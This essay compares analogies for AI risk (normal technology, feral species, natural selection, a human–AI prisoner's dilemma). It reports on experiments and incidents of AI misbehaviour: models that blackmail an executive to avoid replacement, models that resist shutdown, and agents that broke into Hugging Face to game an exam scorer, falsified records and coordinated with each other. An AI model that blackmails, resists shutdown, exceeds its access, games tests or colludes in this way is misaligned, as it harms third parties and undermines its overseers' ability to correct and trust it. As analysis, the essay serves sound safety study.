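The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe it as a tool that people can and should control, and class it with electricity and the internet. Narayanan nonetheless says in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI may change the world as much as the industrial revolutions did, but over decades.

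They expect this to be slow because a new method has no effect on the economy until somebody turns it into a product, and other people then have to adopt the product and reorganise their work around it. For example, Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but American factories gained little from electric motors until the 1920s, after their owners had redesigned the buildings. Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. Self-driving cars can't be allowed to crash millions of times in order to learn, the way a chess program learns by losing games.

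On this view, people stay in charge, and controlling AI becomes a larger part of their jobs. The dangers, such as accidents, misuse and inequality, resemble those of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor considered catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, argues that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful. Hospitals and courts may rely on decades-old statistical methods, but doctors and lawyers consult chatbots without waiting for their institutions. The group worries most about the AI companies, which can use a new system to build the next one as soon as the new system works. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI by August 2024, but for at most 3.5 per cent of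 working hours. That small share of hours matters less if the important users are a few thousand researchers.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the theory. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in response that September, treats the incidents mainly as security failures. It distinguishes alignment from control, which limits from outside what a system can do, and says OpenAI neglected known control methods that would have prevented the break-in. It calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do. It also calls for much more investment in control, because today's methods won't be enough for more capable agents.

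Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, relied too much on companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in a single field such as cybersecurity. The admission about testing affects the core of their theory, which was reassuring because products spread slowly through cautious institutions. An agent that does harm while its maker is still testing it hasn't reached those institutions yet.

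Kapoor and Narayanan think another part of the theory has held up. It predicted continuity, and the agents did misbehave in public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. But people who expect a catastrophe also expect smaller incidents to come first, and the known cases would not include an agent that hid its tracks well. Kapoor and Narayanan say it remains to be seen whether companies will change their behaviour after these warnings. Such a change would be better evidence for the theory.

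Past technologies gave people time to adapt because they spread through institutions. AI spreads this way when a hospital buys it, but not when a company runs it in its own data centre, so the comparison may hold for only some of AI's effects. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) responds to a critic who accepts the comparison for jobs, where the changes have been slow so far. He rejects it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, because new capabilities can emerge that make AI dangerous in one field after another.

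Unlike most of the others, the comparison with normal technology makes predictions, although "normal" covers a great deal. Derek Thompson's list of what Narayanan and Kapoor regard as normal for a new technology includes financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and an early period of chaos over safety. If all of these are normal, none of them counts against the theory. A sudden end to most human work would count against it, but it is less clear whether a gradual one would. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines took over physical work, people could still earn a living by mental work, and raises the question of how they would earn one once machines had taken over that too. That change would not be normal even if it took forty years.

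### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print and libraries, which also give people access to information that others have gathered, and to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what millions of people know or want into something simple enough to use. The price of wheat, for example, reflects harvests and demand all over the world, though nobody could work out the details from the price.

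On this account, the danger comes from what the summary loses and who controls it. If most students ask the same model what to read, they may all read the same books, and writers of less popular books may stop being paid. Printing also caused upheaval, and societies responded with editors, copyright and libel laws.

Agents are harder to fit into this comparison. A library may hold a manual on picking locks, but it can't act on it, whereas a language model that has software tools and repeatedly chooses its own next step can do things that none of its users asked for. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that markets do such things too. In a bank run, every depositor wants only to save their own money, and together they ruin the bank. With this reply, the comparison fits agents better but is much less comforting, because markets and bureaucracies have done enormous harm without malice.

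### Ted Chiang and the ruthless company

In a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that technologists who describe ruthless machines are describing their own companies. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that covers the world with strawberry fields because its only goal is to pick strawberries. Chiang observed that startups behave this way when they pursue growth and destroy their competitors without asking what else they are destroying. He argued that the people who run such companies imagine superintelligence as unrestrained capitalism because they find it hard to imagine anything else. Both the strawberry AI and the company lack what he called insight, the ability to notice what they are doing and ask whether they should.

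Chiang may be right about where the fear of AI comes from, but a fear that people project from their own behavior can still be accurate. Russell's coffee robot would have the same reason to disable people if capitalism had never existed, because disabling anyone who might stop it makes it more likely to deliver the coffee.

Companies may even be evidence for the fear of AI. Cotra has suggested them as an analogy because a company consists of people but often pursues something other than a simple average of what they want. Competition and a measurable goal help cause this, and AI training can involve both. But a company has to act through its employees, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. A company staffed by AI systems would lose much of that restraint.

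Two 2026 articles return to the political side of Chiang's complaint. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* objects that the word "rogue" treats software as human and hides more important issues. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins argues that the word lets companies such as OpenAI avoid responsibility. He says that AI can't act independently, and that nobody seems to have barred OpenAI's agents from the outside databases they entered. That may be true of some incidents, but in the Hugging Face case investigators found that the agents had worked around their restrictions, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. We can also hold a company responsible without denying that its agents choose what to do, just as a court can make an owner pay for a dog's bite without calling the dog a tool.

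Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, offered a comparison that involves no villain. Every's *Agents Find a Way* (2026) describes AI attacks as leaks rather than heists, since water under pressure comes through a crack without any plan. The pressure came from OpenAI training the model to be unusually persistent, and the crack came from leaving out safeguards against hacking. On this view, more persistent agents will cause more incidents, however friendly they are. But the agents also shared discoveries and divided the work among themselves, which water doesn't do, so fixing one leak at a time might not be enough.

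### AI as feral

In *Is AI becoming feral?* (2026), the Oxford scholars Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez look for a word between "doomed" and "under control". Something feral was once tame, slipped out of control and became worse than wild, like the goats that stripped islands of plants after people brought them there. They say people may still be able to stop or change what is happening if they recognize it early.

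Their main example is printing. Gutenberg printed a Latin Bible, but within decades Protestant reformers were using presses to spread pamphlets and translations that the Church could not contain. They write that printing had gone feral until rulers tamed it again, as when King James I commissioned an English Bible under royal and church supervision. They also mention the telegraph, which helped international finance grow and made its crashes worse.

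The goats and the presses are feral in different ways. Goats spread like other invasive species, breeding without help where few animals hunt them. A press can't leave its owner or make more presses. People used presses for purposes their inventor hadn't foreseen, as happens with almost every successful invention, so calling AI feral in that sense predicts very little.

The agents of July 2026 weren't feral in the sense that the goats were, either. They ran on computers that OpenAI controlled and paid for, which makes them more like a dog that has jumped the fence. An AI system would be feral if it found its own computing power and kept itself running. It would then probably be far harder to recapture than to contain in the first place. Conservationists in the Galápagos had to kill well over 100,000 goats, some from helicopters, to clear them from the larger islands.

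Comparing AI to an invasive species would suggest the same thing. But "feral" also implies that the animal used to have an owner, and feral populations often start with animals that somebody lost or abandoned. For AI, this would mean watching systems that nobody looks after any more, such as an agent that a former employee left running. Ravetz and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, although it may be the most useful one to draw from their comparison.

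Their advice is to take weak signals seriously, listen to critics, rehearse scenarios that existing risk models leave out, and prefer measures that people can monitor and reverse. This is sensible for any poorly understood danger, and the word "feral" mainly softens the tone. Their one testable claim is that a company that responds to each incident with more tests and controls may gain false confidence, and that a hurried repair may push the bad behaviour somewhere less visible. Kapoor and Narayanan, by contrast, expect investment in control to do more good than a similar investment in alignment.

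### "Tool" is a comparison too

Calling AI a tool or a technology is also a comparison, and it needs the same test as calling it a predator or an invader. People who use the plainer words often sound as if they had stopped making comparisons, though Narayanan doesn't claim this and says in the interview that the "historical analogy gives us a lot". A hammer is dangerous because somebody swings it badly or its head comes off, and it does nothing by itself. An AI agent can do harm through a careless user or a defect too, but it can also choose a harmful step towards a goal that its user honestly wanted, which someone who thought only of hammers would not look for.

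Calling AI a technology predicts hardly anything about it, because the category includes both vaccines and hydrogen bombs, which governments rightly treat differently. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens argues that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that it belongs with past technologies. Barnett's rule applies here too, because electricity and the internet are selected examples, like the chimpanzee. A fair count would include technologies that act too fast for anyone to supervise.

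In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital installed new automated trading software on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, which still had old code on it. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, and no one acted on them. The old code then began sending out unintended orders, and staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. The firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

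The danger came from the speed of Knight's software and its direct access to the market, and many AI agents have both. The case suggests automatic limits set in advance will work better than people stepping in after something has gone wrong. It is a closer comparison to AI than electricity is, and it supports Ravetz and colleagues on weak signals and hurried repairs. But Knight's program only repeated one mistake very quickly, and did not look for another way into the market when somebody blocked it.

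## Whether AI systems have the drives and selection pressures the comparisons assume

Predators hunt and armies try to win, so comparing AI to either assumes that AI systems have drives, meaning lasting tendencies to seek things such as survival, resources or victory whatever their task. Parasites and invasive species don't need drives. They can become dangerous through selection pressures, which are features of the environment that make some variants spread more than others. A rival species could arise either way. Until recently, the argument over both assumptions was mostly theoretical, but experiments and one serious incident now provide some evidence.

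### Blackmail at a fictional company

The best-known experiment on drives is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), which covered 16 models from several developers. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled a fictional company's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions gave it the goal of serving American interests. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle would replace it that day with a system that shared this outlook, and that Kyle was having an affair.

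Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. GPT-4o did so in only 15 per cent and Qwen3-235B in 9 per cent, and Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added to the prompt.

The researchers then tested the two possible motives separately. Some models misbehaved when they faced only a conflict of goals, with emails assuring them that nobody would replace them, and some misbehaved when they faced only replacement. When the researchers removed both motives, no model misbehaved.

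Instrumental convergence does not explain very well why models resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat. Russell's coffee robot disables people because nobody will fetch the coffee if it is switched off. In this version, the emails described the new model as an improvement with the same priorities, so the work would have continued without Alex. Language models have learned from a great many stories in which characters fight for their lives, and these models may simply have been continuing one.

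Anthropic largely concedes the obvious criticism that its prompts invited the blackmail. The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that nothing else would work, because colleagues had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board was out of reach, and anyone who succeeded Kyle would agree with him. Models generally preferred ethical methods when these were available. The 96 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI assistant would resort to blackmail in ordinary office use. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic used the phrase "extremely contrived" for an even more extreme scenario, in which models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

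Two of the findings are harder to dismiss. Models often went ahead even when the researchers had directly told them not to do such things. When the researchers asked Claude to say first whether it was in a test, it misbehaved more in the runs where it said the situation was real, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were merely playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers didn't control what Claude concluded, so something else about those runs may explain the difference.

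### Switching models off

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested resistance to shutdown more directly. The philosopher Thorstad describes the experiment in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

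The researchers had told the models to finish the problems, though, and the models had no reason to think that shutdown was more than an interruption. When the researchers told them to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67 per cent when the researchers made clear that this applied even in the middle of a task. It fell to 2 per cent only when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

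Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested three leading models. Resistance to shutdown disappeared when they explained exactly how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them and they would be wiped. A model with a drive to survive should have resisted more after being told this. The result suggests that much of the original resistance came from confusion about which instruction mattered most.

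Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe:

- Nothing harmful depended on the maths problems.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the stubborn resistance came from Grok 4.
- Clearer instructions removed the resistance.

The third reason is less reassuring than it sounds, because the most capable models were the ones that resisted before anyone told them to comply. A 2 per cent failure rate would also be serious in a system that people had to shut down thousands of times a day. But the experiments don't show a general drive to survive, and companies have since replaced the models tested.

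Thorstad also questions the theory, arguing that staying switched on may help an agent reach one of its goals without helping it satisfy all of them together. A robot whose goals are to fetch coffee and to respect people's wishes might do best by letting them switch it off. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals, so an agent with those goals would have a reason not to cause one.

Elliott Thornley has proved, under six assumptions, that an agent will reliably try to stop people pressing its shutdown button whenever it expects a better result from staying on. One of the assumptions is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself. Such an agent may lack a preference that depends on what people ask for. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. Developers might be able to train this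 kind of preference, which is different from a preference for shutdown, but it might not survive in a much more capable system.

### What happened at Hugging Face

No one scripted a scenario for the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it, and studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

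OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a hacking exam. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness, which is impossible for perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some, mostly those with impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

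Within hours the agents had worked out the answers to the exam, but they believed that a scorer would read their working and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check their working, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

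The investigators used an AI system to sort the reasons that 100 agents gave as they joined the attack. Most agents gave several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Infrastructure or login details that agents could share | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| Another agent's assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
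| Restarting or replacing the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the sorting in detail.

These agents did not put their own survival first. Several ended their own runs, or risked doing so, to find out something that would help the others. One with a very large remaining budget hesitated but agreed after other agents pressed it. This behavior was not purely altruistic, because some of them believed they had already failed the exam and had nothing to lose. The incident is better evidence for a drive to acquire resources than for a drive to survive. Two thirds of the sample wanted infrastructure or login details for general use, and many had no clear idea how these would help. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly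 this behavior, although the agents wanted these things only for an exam.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. This rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. No agent alerted a human, and across all the transcripts the investigators found at most six agents that considered it. The agents often tried to get past automated security checks but seldom wrote about hiding from people. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, and all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small trials.

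An impossible hacking exam encourages cheating, just as Anthropic's emails encouraged blackmail. But here the harm was real, and OpenAI had not planned it. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so their behaviour may not be typical. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They suspect it read the agents' actions too charitably, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

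### Students, soldiers or bees?

Of the military and biological comparisons, an army seems the closest in organisation, but an army has an enemy, which the agents did not seem to have. A few agents assigned work to hundreds of others, many of the rest specialised, and some accepted losses for the common good. Hugging Face was an obstacle to something they were trying to get, and they showed no sign of trying to defeat it or keep what they had taken. When the company locked them out, some of those still running decided to wait.

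The agents' readiness to sacrifice themselves is more like that of worker bees. Exact copies would have a relatedness of 1 in Hamilton's rule, so natural selection would favor any sacrifice that helped the others more than it harmed the agent making it. That fits what the agents did, but natural selection is very unlikely to have been the cause, since no agent left offspring. Training is a more likely cause. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases.

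The attack also spread a little like an infection. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined it. They joined because they had read the messages and thought the project useful, so it is hard to say whether they were infected or persuaded, as it was with users of Spiral Personas.

The agents are better compared to students who break into the examiner's office to find out how the paper will be marked. This comparison explains why the agents stole from a company they had nothing against. Unlike the other comparisons, it also implies that break-ins should become rarer if every task is solvable, or if agents can get credit for reporting that a task is impossible. Developers could test this cheaply. An important difference is that fear of expulsion keeps most students out of the office, while the agents had nothing comparable to fear.

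It is still unclear where the behaviour came from. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so training may have rewarded the habit. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such misbehaviour. If they did, the agents learned the habit, and better training might remove it. The same conduct without any such reward would be much stronger evidence for a drive that arises by itself.

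### Hendrycks on natural selection

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, writing in Quillette (2026), finds it strange that the debate about AI risk pays so much attention to instrumental convergence. He considers its assumptions doubtful, but argues that natural selection is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works as well in computers as in living things.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection will do this to AI. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Natural selection occurs whenever all three hold, and AI seems to meet them:

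1. **Variation:** Companies build different models, and users adapt them to different purposes.
2. **Inheritance:** New models keep many features of earlier ones, and companies copy what works for their rivals.
3. **Differential success:** People use and copy some models more than others.

Hendrycks adds that selection usually favours selfishness. Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will usually earn more, so other companies will copy it. He expects the same process to favour agents that deceive people, gather power and make themselves hard to switch off. This can happen even if some developers build perfectly safe systems.

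*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses "selfish" in a special sense, for any trait that expands AI's influence at people's expense. An AI that helps people build cleverer but less understandable AIs counts as selfish, even if it is only doing what its users asked.

Selection can make a rare trait common even when the trait's advantage is small. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have weak scruples, and in each generation people copy them at a rate 10 per cent higher than the others. After about 48 generations they will be half of the population. This takes 16 years if a generation is the four months between one model and the next, or seven weeks if users copy and adjust their agents every day.

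### Boudry and Friederich on breeding dogs

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that it will therefore become selfish. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI and then drawing conclusions that hold only for blind selection.

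Some writers regard an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard AI is thoroughly domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. These writers also point out that evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small changes passed from parent to offspring, while engineers can redesign a system from scratch or borrow an idea from a competitor. This makes selfishness less likely to build up over many generations.

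Boudry and Friederich admit that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Breeders also get traits they did not select for. Belyaev selected his foxes only for tameness, but some also developed floppy ears. OpenAI's research model was unusually persistent, which is useful when an agent has a hard problem but dangerous when the problem is impossible.

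An AI might also notice what its breeders are looking for and pretend to have it. Boudry and Friederich reply that only an already selfish AI would bother to pretend, so deception can't explain how selfishness arises. The Hugging Face agents cast some doubt on this. They tried hard to deceive a scorer, and some did so while helping others at the expense of their own chances. Wanting to pass a test is enough of a motive for deception. If a company uses tests to decide which models to keep, such deception could hide other faults from it, including selfish ones.

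### Can companies afford to be careful breeders?

Competition may leave AI developers with less choice than dog breeders have, because a breeder who rejects a vicious puppy loses a few hundred pounds, while a company that rejects a capable model may lose its place in the market. Hendrycks thinks companies that insist on strict limits will lose to those that do not. He points out that the industry has already moved from programs people could follow step by step to neural networks that nobody fully understands.

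Both sides' arguments fit into one small calculation. Let s be the commercial advantage of agents with weak scruples, and d the share of them that testing removes in each generation. They spread if

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1

If dangerous variants have a selective advantage, s, of 10 per cent, they die out when the share that tests catch in each generation, d, is above about 9 per cent. If the advantage is 50 per cent, the tests have to catch more than a third. Boudry and Friederich in effect expect s to be small or negative, because customers and regulators dislike dangerous products, and d to be large. Hendrycks expects the opposite. Nobody has measured either, and agents that learn to deceive their testers would lower d.

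Boudry and Friederich cite aviation as evidence that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly through regulation and partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

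Markets punish companies much more reliably for harming customers than for harming outsiders, which is why governments have had to make laws about pollution. Aviation is an encouraging precedent, but an airliner crash kills the airline's own customers, whereas Hugging Face was harmed by an experiment at OpenAI, not by a product it had chosen. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor and is harder to understand. They answer that early farmers bred useful crops without knowing anything about genes, though new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

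The Hugging Face incident also contains a small case of selection without a human breeder. Several agents independently found ways to falsify their records. Other agents ignored the first few versions but widely copied one that came with ready-made code and instructions. The versions varied, copying preserved their features, and some spread more widely than others. The agents chose which version to copy with some foresight, so this was neither blind selection nor domestication by humans.

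### Can AI systems copy themselves?

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point, that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing power and money. In April 2026 the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, Viktor Müller and others warned of something similar in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in *PNAS*. They fear that such systems would divert energy and computing power that people need, as TechRadar reports, and could do so long before AI matched humans at everything.

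According to Stuff, they also argue that an AI could take a shortcut that animals lack by working out which abilities it needed to survive, then finding the code for them and adding it to itself. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up useful genes from other species, but they don't plan it.

Their main recommendation, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that people must keep complete, central control over how AI systems reproduce. Boudry replied in July with *Domesticated, not feral*, whose subtitle calls evolvable AI "not yet a Darwinian threat" (prior probability, *Is evolvable AI a threat?*). Both sides think the danger depends on who controls reproduction, and they differ mainly over how soon people might lose that control.

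The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured some of the abilities a model would need to replicate itself. It reports that success rates on its tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. The tests took place in controlled settings and covered separate steps, such as obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running.

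A system has to manage all of these parts to replicate. If there were four, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of success, an attempt would succeed about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). At that rate, eight attempts per copy would bring R0, the average number of new copies each one makes, above 1. Real defenders would make each part harder and react to the first failures, so the true success rate could be far lower.

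Size has been another obstacle, because the most capable models need data centres. A theoretical biologist who writes the Substack newsletter alexwasburne expects this to change as companies develop smaller models for particular tasks. He cites the ecologist David Tilman's rule that when species compete for the same scarce resource, the winner is the one that can keep reproducing at the lowest level of that resource. A small model that could copy itself between laptops might therefore outlast a much more capable one that needed a data centre.

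He adds that tools, from obsidian blades to telephones, have always multiplied, but only because people made more of them. The tests show that AI systems are becoming able to multiply without human help, but not that any system would try to do so without being asked.

### What each comparison assumes

Several of the observations in the last column would require experiments that developers could already run.

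| Comparison | Drive or selection pressure it needs | Evidence for | Evidence against | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | A drive to attack or exploit people | Blackmail in staged tests | Models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any | Whether models harm people when it serves no other goal |
| Rival species | A tendency to gather resources whatever the task | Two thirds of the sampled Hugging Face attackers wanted infrastructure or login details to share | They wanted these for an exam, and some gave up their own runs | Whether agents with easy tasks still gather more than they need |
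| Pathogen or parasite | Selection for text or software that spreads at its host's expense | Users shared seeds for Spiral Personas; agents copied a handy way of falsifying records | Many personas may have arisen without seeds | A family tree in which harmful variants leave the most descendants |
| Alien invader or conqueror | A drive to take control and keep it | Agents took over parts of a company's systems | Some of those locked out simply waited | Whether agents defend their access against a clear order to stop |
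| Invasive or feral species | Copying that people do not control, with variation | Success on self-replication tests rose to over 60 per cent | The tests covered separate parts of the job in controlled settings | A complete test against realistic defences, and a watch for unprompted attempts |
| Enemy army | A shared aim that conflicts with ours, and coordination | About 700 agents joined one attack and divided the work | Their aim was to pass an exam | Whether agents still combine against people when it earns them no marks |
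| Worthy successor | Selection for values that people would endorse | Developers choose which models to keep; one agent vetoed a dishonest email | Ethical doubts rarely stopped the attack; competition may reward weak scruples | Whether models keep to good values when this costs them the task and they think nobody is checking |

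## Whether humans and AI would fight or trade

Comparing AI to a predator, an invader or an enemy army implies that whatever one side gains, the other loses. That is true of a wolf and a deer, but a baker and his customers can both gain from a sale even if their aims differ. Humans and an AI with conflicting goals might also both do better by trading than by fighting. Whether they would trade depends on what each expects to gain from peace and whether each can trust the other to keep it.

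### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an AI with roughly human abilities that plans ahead and has goals that partly conflict with ours. Under current law, the company that made the AI would own it. The company would lose money whenever the AI pursued its own goals, so it would want to retrain or replace the AI, and the courts and police would support the company. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to disable people first.

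The illustrative numbers below show how good each outcome is, first for humans and then for the AI. (Salib and Goldstein use the same numbers multiplied by 1,000.) A human "attack" includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI keeps the peace, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by keeping the peace. Humans therefore do better by attacking whatever the AI does, and the same is true for the AI. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would each get if neither attacked.

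If mutual peace were worth 6 to each side and nothing else changed, neither side would have a reason to attack a peaceful opponent, because it would get 5 instead of 6. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, because it would get 1 instead of 0. Mutual attack would therefore remain an equilibrium, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge.

The outcome then depends on trust. If humans think that the AI will keep the peace with probability q, keeping the peace is worth 6q to them and attacking is worth 5q + (1 − q). Peace is better only if q is above 50 per cent. If mutual peace were worth 10 instead of 6, a probability of 17 per cent would be enough. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also describes a game in which cooperation pays more than dominance, and expresses the hope that signs of human goodwill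 will help the players cooperate.

The matrix applies only if an AI loses something when people switch it off or retrain it. In tests, leading models stopped resisting shutdown once their instructions were clear, so the dilemma may not yet apply to them. It would apply to a system that cared about what happened after it was gone.

### How ordinary contracts could help

To keep humans and AI from fighting, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue, which companies already have. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. Because each bargain would be small, a court could deal with cheating by either side. Salib and Goldstein reject a treaty in which humans and the AI promise not to attack each other, because if the AI broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

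In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, so after 1,667 bargains the total value of trade exceeds that of an attack. If one side thinks the other is only 50% likely to keep the peace, peace is still its better choice once trade is worth a total of 6,000, which takes 2,000 bargains.

This calculation treats a bargain in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more bargains were needed. But if each bargain counts for 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000 (3 ÷ 0.0006), and with any steeper discount trade is always worth less than attacking. A small chance that trade will end before the next bargain has the same effect, even if the AI is patient. A known end would be worse, because both sides would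 plan to attack at the last bargain, which would give each a reason to attack at the one before it, and so on back to the first.

A right not to be switched off would do less than a right to trade, because it only moves value from humans to the AI. In the first matrix, humans might make an obedient AI work for them, keeping 3.5 and leaving it 1.5. The AI would prefer this to the 1 it gets from open conflict, and humans would prefer it to the 3 they get from leaving the AI alone. But if a successful surprise attack were worth less than 4, no division would satisfy both, because humans would need more than 3 and the AI more than 1.

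An AI that owns property also has something to lose, so courts could fine it. This could matter because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face believed they had already failed their exam and had no reason to hold back.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. And none of these cases involved a partner whose abilities were growing far beyond the other's.

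*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) cites *Raid or Trade?*, a 1994 paper by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney that describes a less comforting precedent. They argued that white settlers in North America often bought land from Native Americans while fighting was expensive for the settlers, and took more of it by force once a standing army fought for them.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

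Trade can keep the peace in the long run only if humans still have something to sell once AI is better than them at every job. Salib and Goldstein think humans might, because of comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they would give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in an hour a human can write 1 report or do 2 repairs, while an AI can write 100 reports or do 50 repairs. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could write 2 reports, whereas the human could write only half a report. Both therefore gain if they trade one report for one repair. The human spends an hour doing 2 repairs and receives 2 reports that would have taken two hours to write. The AI spends 72 seconds writing those reports instead of 144 seconds doing the repairs itself.

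Both sides gain if a repair trades for anything between half a report and 2 reports. The human can therefore earn at most 4 reports an hour. That limit stays the same if the AI becomes ten times faster at both jobs, because the AI could still write 2 reports in the time it takes to do one repair.

But the human also has to live on these earnings. Suppose that feeding and housing one person for a day takes land and energy that could instead run the AI for half an hour, long enough to write 50 reports. The owner of the land and energy can then charge the person up to 50 reports for them, but someone who works ten hours earns at most 40. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the same land and energy are worth 500 reports, and the person still earns at most 40. Both sides gain from trade at every stage, but those gains don't guarantee the person a living. This is ecological competition working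 through prices. Horses were displaced in roughly the same way, even though they could pull a cart as well as before.

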